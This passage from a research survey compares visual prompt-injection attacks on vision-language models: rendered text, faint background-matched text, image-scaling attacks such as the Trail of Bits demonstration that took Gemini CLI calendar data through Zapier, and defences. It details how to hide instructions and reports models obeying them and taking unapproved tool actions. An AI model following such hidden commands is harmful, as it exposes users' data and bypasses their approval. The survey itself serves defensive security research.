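| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% |

Putting the text in an image never raised the attack success rate, and lowered it on every model where the typed attack had worked at all. The protection was far from complete on Grok, Qwen and the two Gemini models. Misread account numbers might explain some failed attacks on AgentDojo, but probably not many, because counting attempts with wrong or missing details as successes raised the rates for images by at most 6.2 points and the rates for text by nearly as much.

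Zhang and colleagues also let attackers adapt. One program learned to write short suffixes by reinforcement learning, another used a language model to rewrite entire injections, and seven experts spent 144 hours attacking by hand. The researchers pooled the resulting attacks and replayed them on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks, counting a task as compromised if any attack worked.

| Model | Typed text | Image |
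|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

The defence made a large difference on Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It also had little effect on the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The human attacks alone gave the same rates for these two models, and each drop amounts to one of the 42 tasks that the experts attempted. The advantage of typed text may therefore be small on models that already resist most typed injections, though 42 tasks are too few to be sure.

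### What the defence costs

A defence that hides the attacker's command could also hide the information the user needs. On DirectInject without attacks, every model completed all the legitimate tasks in both forms. On AgentDojo without attacks, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's completion rate fell from 100% to 90.8%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 80.8% to 87.7%. Under attack, the changes ranged from a loss of 14.4 points for Grok 4.3 to a gain of 9.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably gained because some typed attacks had disrupted the format of its answers.

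Programming performance fell more, because an edit to a file has to match the existing code exactly. On a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the share solved fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the model had misquoted the code rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although it could often try again. The defence also raised the cost of running the models by 26% to 55% on this benchmark and a customer service benchmark.

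It offers no protection against an attacker whose input is already an image. For direct rendering, it is mainly useful as a controlled comparison, which shows that most models obey the same words less often in a picture than when typed.

### Where the gap comes from

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to training on typed instructions. They tested this by comparing four open models before and after instruction training. In Qwen3.5-9B, the training raised attack success from 2.4% to 69.0% for text, but only from 0% to 4.8% for images. They also trained three open models on about 12,400 harmless instructions rendered as images, which raised the success rate of image attacks by 13 to 19 percentage points.

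The second test had no comparison group trained on typed instructions, so some of the increase could come from additional training in following instructions generally. Still, the gap seems to result from current training, and it could shrink as developers train models to operate computers through screenshots, which would make direct rendering more effective without any change to the attack.

### Three commands in the same documents

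*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the gap depends on what the attacker asks for. The researchers planted commands in 191 documents, each with a question for the model to answer, and presented the documents both as text and as page images. A system prompt told the model not to trust the documents. One command told the model to append a marker to its answer, another to put the marker and the answer in a set format, and a third to replace the answer with a fixed phrase.

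| Model | Append, text → image | Format, text → image | Replace, text → image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8% → 5.0% | 71.7% → 11.4% | 98.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0% → 0% | 72.1% → 0% | 29.5% → 1.1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5% → 0% | 5.1% → 0% | 0.9% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0% → 47.3% | 97.9% → 59.8% | 30.6% → 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1% → 4.5% | 61.6% → 1.9% | 0.2% → 0% |
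| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9% → 0.6% | 89.3% → 6.7% | 3.6% → 0% |

Replacing the answer was the hardest command to get Gemini to follow, as one would expect, since it leaves nothing of the user's request. Qwen, however, replaced its answer 78% of the time when a picture told it to, even though it ignored most pictured commands to add to its answer or format it.

On Qwen, larger letters and a sharper image each raised the rate of replaced answers by more than 25 points. Making the image coarser can therefore serve as a defence, but at the coarsest setting Qwen also answered ordinary questions less well. Even at the default setting, Qwen's score with document images on questions that required combining two passages was only 62% of its score with typed documents, though most of the other models lost little or nothing.

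Trying several wordings of a command removed much of the protection on some models. Liu and colleagues placed commands on a separate page and tried up to eight wordings per document. After eight tries on Qwen, the gap between typed text and images for the append command shrank from 37 points to 3, and the format command worked every time in both forms. Gemini showed a similar pattern for these two commands, but GPT-5-nano still had a clear gap for all three.

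### Commands that models read but did not follow

If attacks in images have a low success rate, the cause could be that models read the text poorly. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) reports that models often do worse on a task when its text is shown as an image, partly because they are less likely to reason step by step. The difference was much smaller on realistic pages, such as PDFs of research papers, than on artificially drawn text. The gap between image and typed attacks may therefore be smaller for scanned documents than experiments with plain black letters on white suggest, although that study did not test attacks.

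Liu and colleagues found strong evidence that difficulty reading pictured commands does not fully explain why models fail to follow them. When asked, Gemini copied out or identified the pictured commands to append and format more than 90% of the time, but on the same documents it carried out only 38% of the append commands and 58% of the format commands. GPT-5-nano copied or identified more than half and carried out none.

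They also ran OCR on the page images and gave Qwen the text. Qwen followed 42% of the append and format commands in the OCR text, compared with 71% in the original text and 1% in the images. The OCR text contained recognition errors, so better legibility can't explain why Qwen followed more commands from it than from the images. An application that extracts text from an image and passes it to the model may therefore strengthen the attack. Marking the extracted text as untrusted helped with the larger models in *Repeat-After-Me*, but Qwen's system prompt already contained a similar warning.

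In another experiment on Qwen, Liu and colleagues blocked the rest of the model's input and its answer from drawing on the positions that held the command. Typed commands to append then stopped working, but the success rate of pictured ones fell only from 53% to 47%. Blocking the whole page stopped the pictured commands too. The vision encoder had spread the command into the vectors for other parts of the page, so a defence that hides suspicious text probably has to mask its pixels before the image is encoded.

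### How the results fit together

For an attack to succeed, the model has to read the text, accept it as an instruction and then not refuse it. The overall rate is the product of these steps:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{accept})$$

A picture can change each of these probabilities, but the one that mattered most differed between the experiments. In Cisco's, the user had already told the model to follow the image, so acceptance should have been close to certain, and the differences at readable sizes came mainly from refusal. In *Render Before Reading*, acceptance mattered most because many of the unwanted actions were ordinary ones that a model would have little reason to refuse, such as booking a hotel. Typed text worked better than text in a picture in that experiment.

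Liu and colleagues tested whether models would accept commands in a document by keeping the page the same and changing what the user allowed. When the user permitted the command, Gemini carried out every append and format command, whether it was in text or an image. Permission increased GPT-5-nano's compliance much less with images than with text, so some difference remains even with the user's approval.

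Putting a false statement in a picture can also affect whether a model believes it. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the passage's answer 2.5 times as often when the passage was a picture as when it was text. GPT-4o adopted the answer more often from pictures on one dataset and more often from text on the other. An attacker who wants to plant a false fact may therefore do better with a picture on some models, even where a command would work less well as a picture than as text.

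This variety also means that a low success rate for one command doesn't show general resistance. On page images, the append command succeeded 5% of the time against Qwen and 47% against Gemini, so a tester who tried only that command might choose Qwen as the safer model. The replace command succeeded 78% of the time against Qwen and almost never against Gemini. Averaging the three commands gives 31% for Qwen and 36% for Gemini, which hides these differences. None of the three commands calls a tool or discloses private data, so a model that resisted all of them could still be vulnerable to the most damaging attacks.

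## Visual styling tested with text matched to its background

In most of the tests described so far, anyone who opened the image could have read the instruction. In October 2023, Riley Goodside wrote one in off-white letters on a white square, so the image looked blank. The instruction was to say "I don't know" and then mention a discount at a cosmetics shop. Willison recorded that GPT-4 did both when Goodside asked it to read the image.

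People need a certain amount of contrast to notice text. A model receives pixel values as numbers, so its input preserves a difference of even a few levels on the scale from 0 to 255, although the vision encoder may not detect it. Fainter text is harder for both people and models to read. An attacker needs contrast low enough that people miss the text but high enough that the model still follows it, and such a range may not exist for every model.

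### Hiding text in a photograph

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for that range in photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. They targeted GPT-4-turbo, already an old model when the paper appeared in March. The hidden instruction was to output a fixed word instead of describing the picture, and an attack succeeded if the model complied.

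Their program first divides a photograph into regions, such as sky, water or pavement, with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a published tool that outlines things in images. The program prioritises large regions, because the whole instruction has to fit at a readable size, and uniform ones, because letters that barely differ from their surroundings are hard to read against gravel or leaves. If the instruction doesn't fit into one region, the program splits it across several in reading order. It then chooses a colour close to the background, makes it slightly lighter or darker, and draws the text.

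The researchers compared three ways of matching the text's colour to the background. The simplest gives every letter the average colour of the region. Local matching gives each letter the average colour of the patch behind it, so the text follows gradual changes in the background. Pixel-level blending slightly shifts the original value of each pixel in a letter, so the texture of the surface shows through.

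| Style of the text | Success rate on GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|
| Bright purple, large where it fits | 73–100%, depending on wording |
| Bright purple, small | at most 38% |
| One colour for the region, objects in the photograph named | 64% |
| One colour for the region | 41% |
| Local matching, several regions | at most 25% |
| Local matching, one region | at most 19% |
| Pixel-level blending | at most 10% |

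The attack worked less often the more closely the text matched its background. With pixel-level blending, the model often failed to detect the text at all. A single flat colour probably did better because it gives the letters clean edges. Even letters in the exact average colour of the region worked 18% of the time, presumably because flat letters still differ from a real surface whose colour varies from pixel to pixel.

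The same flatness could make the text easier for a person to notice. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the locally matched text as nearly imperceptible at normal size, but the single-colour text only as a "clean, low-contrast overlay". The 64% result therefore came from text that is easier to see than the text that reached 19% or 25%.

Part of the 64% also comes from the prompt's wording rather than its visibility. The researchers had GPT-4o list the objects in each photograph and added a phrase telling the target model to ignore them. With colour and position unchanged, this raised success from 41% to 64%. The researchers do not make clear whether they included the phrase when testing the other two colourings, so wording might explain some of the gap between the methods.

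Shrinking the text weakened the attack even when colour was no obstacle, so an attacker who makes text both faint and small loses strength for both reasons. Eight wordings that had worked at least 90% of the time in bright purple worked 38% of the time on average at the largest of five small sizes and never worked at the smallest.

These rates probably overstate the threat, because no user request accompanied the images and the instruction only had to override GPT-4-turbo's default behavior of describing them. The samples also look small. The size test used 100 queries for each wording at each size, which would be 20 photographs at five queries each. The researchers expect the attack to work on other models, but they tested only this one, so the 64% is not a general rate for VLMs.

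### Faint text against a user's question

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, by Ruizhe Zhu, tested Llava-Next-72B, a large open model, by asking it to name the breed of the dog or cat in each of 500 photographs from four choices. Without an attack, the model was right 91% of the time. The hidden text was an instruction to give a particular wrong answer.

Zhu's program searches the photograph for the areas with the most consistent colour, without using a segmentation model. It shifts the pixels that form the letters by a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget. Zhu also tried pixel perturbations without letters, under the same budgets.

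| Budget (of 255) | Faint text: attacker's answer | Faint text: any wrong answer | Perturbation: attacker's answer | Perturbation: any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.6% | 41.2% | 7.8% | 20.2% |
| 16 | 65.4% | 66.6% | 11.8% | 25.2% |
| 32 | 76.6% | 77.0% | 12.6% | 36.8% |

When faint text caused a wrong answer, it was nearly always the attacker's. The perturbations mostly caused other wrong answers (drift). They performed this poorly even though Zhu applied them after the model's own preprocessing, an advantage outside attackers usually lack. But Zhu used fairly simple perturbations, because computing them on the full 72-billion-parameter model would have taken too much compute, and more elaborate ones may do better.

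The budget controls how strongly the text contrasts with its background. Each doubling made the letters stand out more, and success rose from about 38% to 77%. Repeating the text in several uniform areas also helped, adding 11 percentage points at the strictest budget. An intermediate letter size worked best there, because very small letters were hard to read and very large ones did not fit within areas of even colour.

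The hidden text conflicted only mildly with the user's request, because the attacker's answer was one of the four choices. A model that followed the hidden text still gave the kind of reply the user expected. An instruction to ignore the question and do something else would be a harder test.

In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,000 photographs, each with a question about an object's type, colour, number or size. To each image they added a sentence telling the model to answer with an unrelated word such as "sorry". An attack counted as successful only if the reply matched that word exactly. They then varied the text's size and opacity.

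| Model | Smallest → largest text | Quarter → full opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-v2.5-VL-72B | 52% → 91% | 49% → 90% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 2% → 69% | 25% → 69% |
| Ovis-v2-16B | 0% → 39% | 18% → 39% |
| InternVL-v2.5-38B | 3% → 26% | 5% → 25% |

Fading the text cut the attacker's successes by roughly half on Qwen and Ovis, and by more on LLaVA and InternVL. Shrinking it reduced them more than fading did on every model except Qwen. Moving the text could also halve the success rate, but the best position varied by model. An attacker who doesn't know which model will process the image therefore has to guess how much the text can be faded or shrunk. Even at a quarter of full opacity, many people would probably see the text on a plain background.

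### Larger models are not always easier to attack

In Zhu's test with a picture of a tiger, only the larger models obeyed the text in the image. The hardest instruction, to pretend that the tiger was a cat, worked only on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These results suggest that whether a model follows text in an image depends on its size, but the test used only one photograph.

The much larger test by Cheng and colleagues showed no consistent relationship between a model's size and how often it followed the text telling it to say "sorry". LLaVA's versions with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters never did, while the 72-billion version did 69% of the time. Qwen's rate rose from 0.3% at 7 billion to 90% at 72 billion. In two other families, the middle-sized model followed the instruction most often. InternVL's rates were 0.1%, 26% and 1.6% at 8, 38 and 78 billion parameters, and Ovis's were 9%, 39% and 14%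 at 8, 16 and 34 billion.

A plausible explanation is that a model must first follow instructions well enough to be worth attacking, and its training then determines whether it can tell whose instructions to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only one of the newest commercial models that still obeyed the faintest text in *Repeat-After-Me*.

### Text in plain sight, and a browser that read faint text

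An attacker can also leave the text legible and make it look as if it belongs. In the surgical video study, Zhang and colleagues took clips that showed bleeding and added text saying there was none. They compared an obvious overlay with two alternatives, small red letters and a line styled like the readout of an operating-room device.

| Accuracy on clips with bleeding | No attack | Obvious overlay | Device readout | Small red text |
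|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The disguised line did as much damage as the overlay on o4-mini-high and nearly as much on Qwen, but little on the Gemini models. These differences are rough estimates because the test used only ten clips, each run three times. The test also covered only false findings, not commands.

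Commands in text matched to its background have worked against a real product. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib), published by the browser company Brave in October 2025, describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's users could take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin put a page online with an instruction in faint letters on a coloured background. When a user took a screenshot, the assistant followed the instruction and used its browser tools for the attacker. Such an assistant can act on any site where the user is logged in, including a bank or mail account.

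Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet ran OCR on the screenshot and passed the text to the language model along with the user's question, without marking where it came from. They couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, the faint letters only had to be hard for a person to see and readable by the OCR program. The model then received an ordinary typed injection, the form that most models follow more readily. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published its post on 21 October. The post demonstrates one attack and gives no success rate.

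### How researchers measured stealth

Nagaraja and colleagues, Zhu, and Clusmann and colleagues all describe their hidden text as hard for people to notice, but none of them showed the images to viewers and counted how many noticed it. The closest evidence in the three studies is that Clusmann and colleagues raised the contrast of the grey text in their published figure so that readers could make it out, which suggests that the original was very faint.

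Researchers tend to use image-similarity scores instead of human viewers. Nagaraja and colleagues mention the mean squared error, which averages the squared change over all pixels, but report no values for it. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports several scores, which show how such measures can mislead. One of them, SSIM, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the original and altered images window by window, then averages the results. On a scale where 100 means identical, the study's own pixel perturbation scored 71 to 73. ATPI, an attack that writes an instruction into the image and tunes the text's colour, size and position so the model can read it easily, scored 98 to 99.

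Taken at face value, written text is far better hidden than a perturbation. But the average depends mostly on how much of the image changes. Suppose letters cover 1% of the windows and ruin them completely, so that those windows score 0 and all the others score 100. The average is

$$0.01 \times 0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$$

and a person could still read the instruction at a glance. The high score doesn't prove that ATPI's text is conspicuous, only that SSIM can't settle the matter.

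Zhu's budget is a better guide for faint text because it caps the contrast of the letters directly, regardless of how much of the background is unchanged. But it doesn't account for the surroundings. Texture hides faint patterns from both people and models, so a shift of 8 levels may be invisible among leaves but noticeable against a clear sky. Placing faint text in uniform areas therefore helps the model read it but also makes people more likely to see it.

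Zhu supports the claim that the attack is hard to see with an example photograph and a comment that the text is really hard to notice. The photograph uses the strictest contrast budget, at which the attack worked 37.6% of the time. The 76.6% success rate comes from letters with four times the contrast, so the evidence that the attack is hard to see and the evidence that it usually succeeds come from different images.

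### Tools

These attacks require very few resources. Nagaraja and colleagues used the segmentation model SAM to find regions, GPT-4o to name objects and ChatGPT to draft the wordings, while Zhu replaced SAM with a simple search for even colour. An attacker can draw the text with an image library and pick a patch of sky by hand in an image editor. None of these steps requires the target model's weights, though a few trial queries help find a contrast the model can still read. Heavy computation is needed only when an attacker combines faint text with optimised noise.

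### Telling the model to ignore text

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the user's prompt. Cheng and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the text in the image and repeated their attacks with six target words. The results below are averages over the six words.

| Model | No defence | Told to ignore text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-v2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 28% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 70% | 19% |
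| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 30% |
| Ovis-v2-16B | 43% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 3% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that models give instructions in images priority over typed ones. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, since the typed sentence prevented at least two thirds of the attacks on all of these five models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Success also depended heavily on the word, which can't be seen in the averages. GPT-4o answered "unknown" in 77% of undefended attacks but "suicide" in only 0.5%, presumably because its safety training discouraged that answer.

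These tests used large, fully opaque text. It is unclear whether the sentence works as well against faint text, although a model that has trouble reading the letters seems unlikely to give them more weight. The larger problem is that many users upload pictures for their text, and someone who wants an invoice summarised can't tell the model to ignore the writing on it.

### Raising the contrast before screening

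OCR screening has an obvious weakness here, because text that is too faint for a person may be too faint for the OCR program as well. A defender can raise the contrast first. The simplest method takes a small window of the image and stretches its brightness values $v$ to fill the whole scale:

$$v' = 255 \times \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

Suppose a window of sky varies by 4 levels and contains letters 8 levels lighter than the sky. The window then spans 12 levels, and stretching multiplies every difference by about 21, so the letters end up 170 levels lighter than the sky. In a window of gravel that spans 120 levels, stretching would only about double the letters' contrast, to 17 levels. The method is strongest in uniform areas, which is where these attacks put their text. The windows have to be small because a whole photograph usually contains both very dark and very bright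 pixels already, so stretching it would change almost nothing.

There is little direct evidence of how well defences work against text matched to its background. Nagaraja and colleagues recommend OCR and sanitising but test neither, and Zhu reports that no defence designed for this attack existed. Zhu also doubts that general defences against perturbations, such as cleaning the image with a diffusion model or adding random noise, would help, because neither fully removes a letter's outline. In the closest test, SnapGuard read each screenshot a second time with near-white areas inverted, which raised its detection rate by nine points. That gain came from web pages, where backgrounds are flatter than in photographs.

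A vision model could read the hidden text instead of an OCR program. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to copy out the instruction in an image, most did so at a high rate for text at quarter opacity, and at an even higher rate for near-black text on black and near-white text on white. The researchers take this as a sign of how subtle an attack can be, but a defender can use the same ability. The small models in their tests look especially suitable for screening, since they read the hidden text well and hardly ever followed it. A larger model used as a screener might carry out the instruction instead of reporting it.

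Only the screener should receive the enhanced copy. If the main model also received it, the enhancement would make faint injected text legible, and legible text works best. Stretching also brings out harmless watermarks and magnifies camera noise and compression marks, which an OCR program may misread as letters. None of these studies measured how many false alarms this would cause on ordinary photographs. A scanner could reduce them by giving more weight to text that appears only after enhancement and reads like a command. That rule would miss the false device readout from the operating room, which is legible without enhancement and contains no command.

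## Text that appears only when the image is shrunk

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published an attack in which the text is unreadable in the full-size picture and appears only when the AI system shrinks the image for the model. Text matched to its background, by contrast, is still in the picture the user sees, even if few people would notice it.

### The Gemini CLI demonstration

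Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's AI assistant for the command line. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets users connect the assistant to outside tools, to link it to Zapier, a service that operates other apps on a user's behalf. In the attack, a user gives the assistant an ordinary-looking image. Shrinking the image makes a hidden instruction legible, and the model follows it by using Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The user doesn't see the reduced image and isn't asked to confirm the action.

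Trail of Bits reports that the attack also worked on Gemini's web interface, Gemini's API (through llm, a separate command-line program), Vertex AI Studio with a Gemini model, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. The firm says its tests showed the problem extends well beyond these products. It gives no success rates.

### How shrinking can change a picture

Suppose a program reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height. Each block of 4 × 4 pixels has to become a single pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, copies one pixel from each block and discards the other fifteen. The share of the original that determines the whole reduced image is

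$$\frac{1}{4 \times 4} = \frac{1}{16} = 6.25\%$$

An attacker who controls the pixels that the program copies when shrinking an image controls the whole image the model receives. If one pixel in a block of sixteen is white and the rest are black, a person sees a dark area with a faint speckle. But if the program copies the white pixel, the reduced pixel is pure white.

Bilinear and bicubic methods blend several neighbouring pixels, but they don't necessarily weight every pixel equally. The table shows their simplest versions, with the sampling point in the middle of the block.

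| Method | Pixels read, out of 16 | Largest weight of any one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 100% |
| Bilinear | 4 | 25% |
| Bicubic | 16 | about a third |
| Area averaging | 16 | 6.25% |

Bicubic reduction reads all sixteen pixels here, but the four in the middle largely determine the result. Most of the others have small negative weights. Even bicubic skips pixels when the image is shrunk further. At a tenth of the original width and height, it reads 16 of every 100.

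*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes unequal weights as the root cause of the attack. It also notes that the popular libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling at some whole-number ratios, because the sampling point can land exactly on one pixel. A developer who chose a blending method may therefore get no blending.

In Trail of Bits' bicubic example, the text sits in a large dark part of the picture. Around the letters, the attack brightens pixels that strongly affect the shrunken image, so the background turns red when the image is shrunk. The letters stay mostly unchanged and appear black on red. The contrast is much weaker at full size.

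Trail of Bits' open-source tool, Anamorpher, creates and displays such images for the three common shrinking methods. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but does need to know how the target system shrinks images. Libraries implement the same method differently, so the firm first sent test patterns through each product and worked out its method from the distortions in the output. Once the method is known, Anamorpher automates much of the remaining work.

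### An old attack on a new kind of system

Researchers had known about the weakness for years. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) used it to make image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent misclassify pictures, even without knowing the exact scaling method. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) defines a successful attack as one where the reduced image matches the attacker's target and the full-size image is indistinguishable from the original. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that an attacker can also use scaling to show people restricted content that the machine marks as harmless.

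Defences followed quickly. In *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020), Quiring, Klein and colleagues presented one that they said prevented every variant of the attack, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) called such attacks "easily blocked". Four years later, the products Trail of Bits tested were still vulnerable. One likely reason is that the earlier attacks mainly concerned older vision systems with a fixed input size. VLMs often accept larger images, but the software around them may still shrink uploads.

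An attacker can also gain more by targeting a VLM than an image classifier. A hidden picture could make a classifier produce a wrong label, but a VLM can read text, so the picture can contain an instruction that an agent can act on.

### Two failures that combined

The calendar theft needed two separate weaknesses. The model received a different image from the one the user saw, and the assistant ran the resulting tool calls without anyone's approval.

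The mismatch was easy to miss in Gemini CLI because a command line often shows no image. Trail of Bits considers it especially serious in Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the full-size image while the model received the reduced one. A user who checked the image on screen would not have seen the hidden text.

The automatic approval came from a setting called "trust", which skips every confirmation for the server concerned. According to Google's documentation for Gemini CLI, the setting is off by default, but Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which switched it on. Google warns users to enable it only for servers "you completely control", and few users have that control over Zapier's servers.

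An instruction in a text file or a plainly legible screenshot could also have exploited the second failure, which was that confirmation was switched off. With confirmation on, the hidden instruction would still have reached the model, but the user would have had a chance to question why a picture had led to an email about their calendar.

### What the vendors changed

Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* quotes a response from Google, Zapier or Genspark. In a September 2026 copy of Zapier's documentation, the setup command for Gemini CLI no longer turns on the trust setting, so Gemini CLI should ask for approval first, which is Google's default. Zapier's page gives no date or reason for the change, which may be unrelated to the demonstration.

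Google also limits what the assistant can do in folders the user has not marked as trusted. According to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the assistant always asks before running a tool there and does not connect to MCP servers. That would have prevented the theft in an untrusted folder, but not in a trusted one. None of these settings changes how the system shrinks images.

### Where the attack fits among the four methods

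The attack shares features with three of the four methods but doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The model receives the instruction as ordinary legible text, as in direct rendering. The user sees a copy in which the instruction is hidden, as in visual styling, but the system's own processing does most of the hiding. The attacker also computes small pixel changes, as in feature alignment, but aims them at the resizer's arithmetic rather than the vision encoder.

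That difference makes the attack easier to reuse on other models. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* notes that a scaling attack does not depend on the model or its features, so a model that resisted every pixel perturbation would still receive the attacker's picture. If two products shrink images the same way, the same file will produce the same text in both.

Once shrinking makes the text legible, the model should be about as likely to follow it as any other text in a picture. Shrinking therefore makes the attack harder to notice than direct rendering, but no stronger. A model that ignores a plainly visible instruction would have no obvious reason to follow the same words just because they had been hidden from the user.

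### Later experiments

Two later studies tried to measure success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly alters a large image and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies to decide which changes to keep. The abstract reports a success rate of 84.5%, while the results section gives 87% for one search method and 91% for another.

These figures are weak evidence about prompt injection. The study used only 20 images, and its results mostly concern changed classifications or decisions, which may be drift. Success was also nearly the same for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic reduction, at 86% to 92%. That is odd for an attack on scaling, since Trail of Bits needed a different approach for each method. The altered images might have confused the model even without shrinking. Zeeshan and Satti report no test with viewers to support their claim that the changes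 are imperceptible, and their average distances correspond to a typical shift of about 18 to 22 levels on the 255-level scale.

The second study is more careful and reaches a more modest result. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to work the shapes of letters into textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, rather than targeting the pixels that a resizer favours. The fine texture obscures the letters at full size, and shrinking the image removes the texture but leaves the letters. They selected training images using an open Qwen model, then tested 300 finished images on four commercial models.

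An attack counted as successful if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. The model did not have to obey the instruction.

| Model | Reduced to 64 pixels wide | Reduced to 128 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.7% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.3% | 7.0% |

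The average fell from 58.75% at 64 pixels to 5.6% at 336 pixels, a width that some vision encoders use. The attack therefore needs much more shrinking than most current systems are likely to apply. This limit applies to the generated scenes but may not apply to Trail of Bits' images. An attack on the resizer's weights depends mainly on the ratio between the original and reduced sizes, so it can work even when the reduced image is large, if the upload is several times larger.

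Zhao and colleagues also placed the images on web pages and had two agents use the pages. Agents that found the hidden instruction usually did nothing harmful. Gemini 3 Flash reported the instruction in 68% of cases and took a relevant harmful action in 4%, compared with a baseline of 2.3%. GPT-4o reported it in 30% of cases and took a relevant harmful action in 3.7%, compared with a baseline of 1.7%. Over 300 cases, the difference from baseline is five or six actions per agent, and chance could explain much of it.

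In the researchers' test, a model did not report the text at full size. They do not claim that people miss it too, and a person who stepped back from the screen might see letters that the model had missed.

### Limiting, previewing and scanning

One apparent fix is to resize images with area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block the same weight. The single white pixel in the earlier example would then produce a brightness of only 255 / 16, or about 16. To make the reduced pixel white, the attacker would have to brighten the whole block, which people would notice. Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, says in BIFOLD's *preventing image scaling attacks on machine learning* that a few algorithms withstand the attack.

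Trail of Bits advises against relying on this, because attacks are not limited to the three common methods. Results from Zhao and colleagues support that advice. In a separate test with an open Qwen model, area averaging reduced the success rate only from 68% to 67%, presumably because it preserves the broad shapes of the letters. Blurring, JPEG compression and random masking did no better. Area averaging is still worth using against the original attack, since it adds little overhead.

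Trail of Bits would prefer that systems limit the dimensions of uploads and not shrink images. The attack doesn't work if nothing resizes the image. People with large phone photos would have to shrink them first, but they could then look at the result before uploading it. Developers who build on another company's model also need to know whether that company resizes images on its own servers.

If an image must be shrunk, the firm recommends showing users the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and APIs. This preview makes the hidden text visible whatever the resizing method, as long as it shows that exact version and not a thumbnail made by different software. But a preview only helps if someone looks at it, and an agent that opens hundreds of web images has no user to inspect each one. Text that is faint even after shrinking could also go unnoticed.

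An OCR scanner should read the reduced copy, because the full-size file may contain no legible text. ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently only in the smaller ones. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images and rejected none of 70 matching clean images. Against an attacker who had adapted to it once, it cut the rate from 42.5% to 15%. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match to the hidden text, the first attack succeeded only 15.7% of the time without the defence, so many of the successes behind the 61.4% figure were probably partial readings. ScaleGuard needs ten readings per image, and the study does not report how long they take.

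### Confirming sensitive actions

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be a system design that requires the user's explicit approval before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. This works wherever the instruction is hidden, and it would have interrupted the theft of calendar data even after the model had followed the instruction.

The value of confirmation depends on how users respond to the requests. Gemini CLI lets them approve an action once, always allow that tool, or always allow every tool on that server. Someone who tires of the prompts and chooses the last option loses the same protection that the trust setting removed in the demonstration. A useful request has to show what data will be sent and where, since a user would learn very little from "use Zapier?" Confirmation also covers only tool calls, so it doesn't help when the hidden text makes the model misreport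 what a document says.

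## Feature alignment tested on closed commercial models

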